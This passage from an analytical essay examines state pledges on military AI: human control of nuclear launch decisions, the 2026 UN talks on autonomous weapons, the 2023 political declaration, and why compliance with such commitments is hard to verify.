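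Even the narrowest limits can be unclear. Anthropic's two limits are worded almost as simply as "no gas", but people can disagree about how much data makes surveillance "mass", or how much a human must decide before a weapon is no longer autonomous. States have argued over the second question for more than a decade. If a company and an army disagree about it on a classified network, the army's interpretation will probably prevail, because only the army can see what happened.

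## States' pledges on military AI

Since 2022, some governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and many have endorsed general principles for military AI. Governments have also spent more than a decade discussing weapons that choose their own targets. Their pledges resemble weapons bans more closely than company promises do, because the parties are armed states that can answer a violation in kind. But none of the pledges gives anyone a right of inspection, and a rival can see even less of what happens in a foreign command post than Anthropic can see of the Pentagon's use of Claude.

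### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their written accounts of the meeting. It created no legal duty, and the two leaders did not define human control or set up any way to verify it.

The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022. In a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they pledged to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That includes the warnings and analysis a leader receives before deciding. A launch would satisfy the narrower Lima wording if a president ordered it in person, even if the order was given because software had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles.

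The other nuclear powers have promised less. Russian doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but Russia has made no joint pledge with the United States about AI. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined a pledge of this kind either, and Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. In late 2025 most states at the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, while the United States and Russia voted against it. A government may object to other parts of a resolution, so those votes don't show that either country plans to automate a launch.

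There is no public evidence on whether any nuclear power keeps its pledge. Governments guard few secrets more closely than how they would order a nuclear strike, and they can keep such secrets for years. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles if nuclear explosions had struck the country and contact with its leaders had been lost. The Western public learned of it only in the 1990s, from former Soviet officials. These officials said designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership chose to keep a few officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

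### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

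- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These are different rules. The first would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the third would let that drone choose targets freely once a general had ordered the offensive. The first is also stricter than American policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it lets the armed forces field weapons that select and attack targets without further human approval, usually after senior officials have reviewed the weapons.

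China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is shorter. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On the day of the meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

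Bessent's interview is therefore the main public evidence of a military understanding, and China's account does not confirm it. In Lima, both governments published the same sentence, so either could quote it to the other. China could ignore Bessent's version without contradicting its own account. Neither his reported remarks nor the Chinese account renewed the Lima statement, although a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military operation.

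A September agreement may prove more useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries decided to open a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. With such a channel, a government could ask about alarming activity before responding, which could keep it from mistaking an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Neither government could use the channel to verify the other's promises.

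### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, as usually defined, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

Most states say they want rules on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Later resolutions passed by 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions are not binding, and as the yearly votes for the mine ban have shown, a vote is a poor guide to what a government will do when it wants a weapon. The change in the American vote is more informative, because the United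 States makes and uses advanced weapons.

The convention held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, 50 states led by Ireland had asked beforehand for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law.

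*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with clear majority support. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its operative parts, with "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

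At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the draft contained neither, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the outcome and adds that the work should finish by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, writing in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account supports the charge against Russia better, since Russia held out in the final hours. He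 describes the American role mostly as weakening earlier drafts.

The convention's consensus rule lets any party block a decision, and the leading military powers do so when they value the weapon. The parties adopted the laser protocol in 1995, once the United States had dropped its opposition.

States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for mines and cluster munitions, and Løvold thinks they now must. Without the main producers, such a treaty would have to rely on stigma. The stigma against mines had the least effect on governments that thought they needed them.

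### The declaration of 2023

The United States also promoted a looser set of principles. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsers agree, among other things, to:

- review new systems for compliance with international law
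- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- test systems thoroughly and train the people who use them
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The February version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which was its most definite rule. The United States left it out of the November version, the one that states endorsed.

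The remaining commitments mostly describe how a competent army would buy and use any complicated machine. A commander has little use for a system that nobody has tested or can turn off. States that endorse these commitments therefore give up little, as AI companies did with the public reports they found easiest to deliver.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic assessment of whether endorsers follow the declaration. Endorsers do not have to report on their own compliance, and most of the measures concern internal procedures. Campaigners cannot count inadequate software tests the way they can count civilian deaths from explosive weapons, because an attack that goes wrong does not reveal how the army tested the system.

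Support for such principles has also weakened. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

### The same drone, with or without a human

A battleship's guns are easy to see, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera and explosive, and may differ only in a software setting. An army can change the software overnight, so an inspector who found a human in control one day couldn't be sure that was still true the next.

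The best-known suspected case of a weapon choosing its own target comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons, including a Turkish model, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen a target by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target. Investigators had photographs of the wreckage and could identify the model, but they could not determine from this who or what had chosen the target.

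A missing radio signal does not prove that a drone is autonomous either. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio link. An enemy listening for signals cannot tell such a drone from an autonomous one, even though a person steers it all the way to the target. A captured drone's computer might hold a record of its last flight, but the computer may not survive the explosion, and the drone's owner can encrypt or erase the record.

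Even complete access to the software would not show how much a human had decided. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examine each target independently. If one operator supervised 100 drones and each proposed a target every ten minutes, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each decision. A human would be involved every time, as Bessent's first formula requires, but would have little chance to notice a mistake.

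ABC News reports that, according to activists, armies have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not widely. No treaty specifically forbids such weapons, so their use is not evidence of broken promises. But it suggests that a future ban would come after armies had begun to use the weapon, whereas the laser protocol came before armies had used the weapon it bans.

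### Crootof's argument and the case for narrow bans

Campaigners for a treaty often cite the laser protocol to show that states can ban a weapon in advance. In her 2015 article on that precedent, Crootof argues that the comparison fails because autonomous weapons have few of the traits she associates with successful bans, while blinding lasers had most of them.

Some militaries already depended on autonomous weapons when she wrote. Ships carried guns that could detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would often be too slow. Israel had developed a drone that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars. These weapons are effective, and the injuries they cause are not distinctive, since a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine aimed it. States also disagree about what counts as autonomous, so a broad ban would lack the clear line that helped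 the laser protocol.

Events since 2015 have mostly strengthened her argument. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use dazzlers and guns. The obvious substitute for an autonomous drone is one with a remote pilot, but in Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone. This makes software that can keep a drone on course for its target after the link fails more valuable. Fibre-optic cable avoids the jamming, but it limits a drone's range and can snag or break.

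Crootof's argument is weaker against a narrower ban. Scharre and Lamberth agree that states probably cannot prohibit all military AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses. But they think rules on particular uses may work, and call it "oversimplified" to suppose that states never restrict a useful weapon. Such rules would need a line as simple as "no gas". Crootof also favours clear and narrow prohibitions, so the three writers disagree less than the titles of their works suggest.

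It is hard to draft a ban that is narrow enough for states to accept but still prevents something. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it characterised as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon had to meet all these criteria, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to own, since a commander needs to be able to call off an attack. Such a rule might hold for as long as the ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, because armies have little use for either kind of weapon.

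Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for stricter rules: a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, a ban on unpredictable ones, and limits on the rest. A ship's missile defence would stay legal, and "no machine may choose a human target" is nearly as simple as "no gas". But a doctor can recognise the traces gas leaves, while a drone causes the same wounds whether a person or a machine chose the target, so the enemy could not tell whether the rule had been broken and when to retaliate. Armies at war would also want the banned weapons more than any army wanted gas.

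### Nuclear command compared with the other pledges

The case for a narrow ban is stronger for nuclear command than for drones, which almost any army can buy. Only the nine states with nuclear weapons would have to cooperate on nuclear command. The table compares the Lima pledge, a possible treaty on autonomous weapons, and the 2023 declaration. It omits the Shenzhen understanding because too little of it is public to rate.

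| Feature | Human control of nuclear use | A ban on autonomous weapons | The 2023 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value of what is banned | Strong for states whose weapons would survive a first strike, weaker for others | Weak, and weaker where jamming is common | Strong: endorsers give up little |
| Stigma | Strong | Moderate, but weakest where armies want the weapon | Weak: few people have heard of it |
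| Visible and attributable violations | Very weak | Weak: others see the attack but not who chose the target | Very weak |
| Reciprocity | Moderate: each side fears the other's automation, but cannot see it | Weak: an enemy cannot tell when to retaliate | Very weak |
| Clear rule that few people can break | Strong for the launch decision, weak for warning systems | Weak: any unit with the software may be able to switch it on | Weak |

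The pledge on nuclear command relies mainly on each state's own reasons to keep it. A leader who lets software order a launch gives up the country's most important decision, and a fault in the software may destroy the country. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Governments can see the value of an officer like Petrov without a treaty. The Soviet decision to keep officers inside Perimeter supports this, since the leadership made it in secret and had no pledge to keep.

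Those reasons are weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war. Such a state might consider an automatic response the only way to guarantee retaliation, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. A country with a small arsenal on land has more cause to fear this than one with submarines at sea. It might even want its enemies to believe that retaliation was automatic, even if it wasn't, because that belief would deter them.

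### Whether a pledge that costs nothing restrains anything

The Lima pledge may have changed nothing if nuclear powers would keep humans in control of nuclear weapons anyway. The Seabed Treaty similarly has a perfect record largely because its parties had little interest in putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. Such a pledge could still matter if a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

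Suppose a leader thinks that automating would do 1 unit of harm through the risk of accidental war, whatever the rival does. Keeping humans in charge would do 5 units of harm if the rival had automated, because the rival could act first, and no harm if it had not. The leader will automate if they think the chance that the rival has automated is above 20%. A pledge that lowers this estimate from 25% to 15% prevents a dangerous step that neither side wanted. If the estimate is already 5%, the pledge makes no difference. The numbers are invented, but Ken Alibek's belief that the Americans were secretly making biological weapons shows that such suspicions can last for years and be wrong.

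Signing a pledge reveals little, because a government that was automating in secret would also have good reason to sign. Rivals would learn more from acts that would be awkward for such a government. In December 2024, for example, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A president can try to get around the law, but officials who refuse to help can cite it. China has no independent legislature or press through which outsiders might learn of a similar dispute.

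Inspection could not easily verify that a human has to approve a nuclear launch. To prove it, a state would have to show how its orders travel from the leader to the missile, and an enemy could use that knowledge to block them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, reassuring other states would almost certainly require more access than any nuclear power could safely give.

The pledge also leaves out the uses of AI that armed forces are most likely to want. Software that sorts satellite images or recommends a response can save minutes when a leader has little time to decide. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take ten minutes or less. As warning times shrink, a leader may start approving whatever the system recommends, much as an operator with six seconds per target would. Such approval would not breach the Lima wording.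 The broader American, British and French commitment of 2022 does cover the information that reaches a leader, but China has not joined it.
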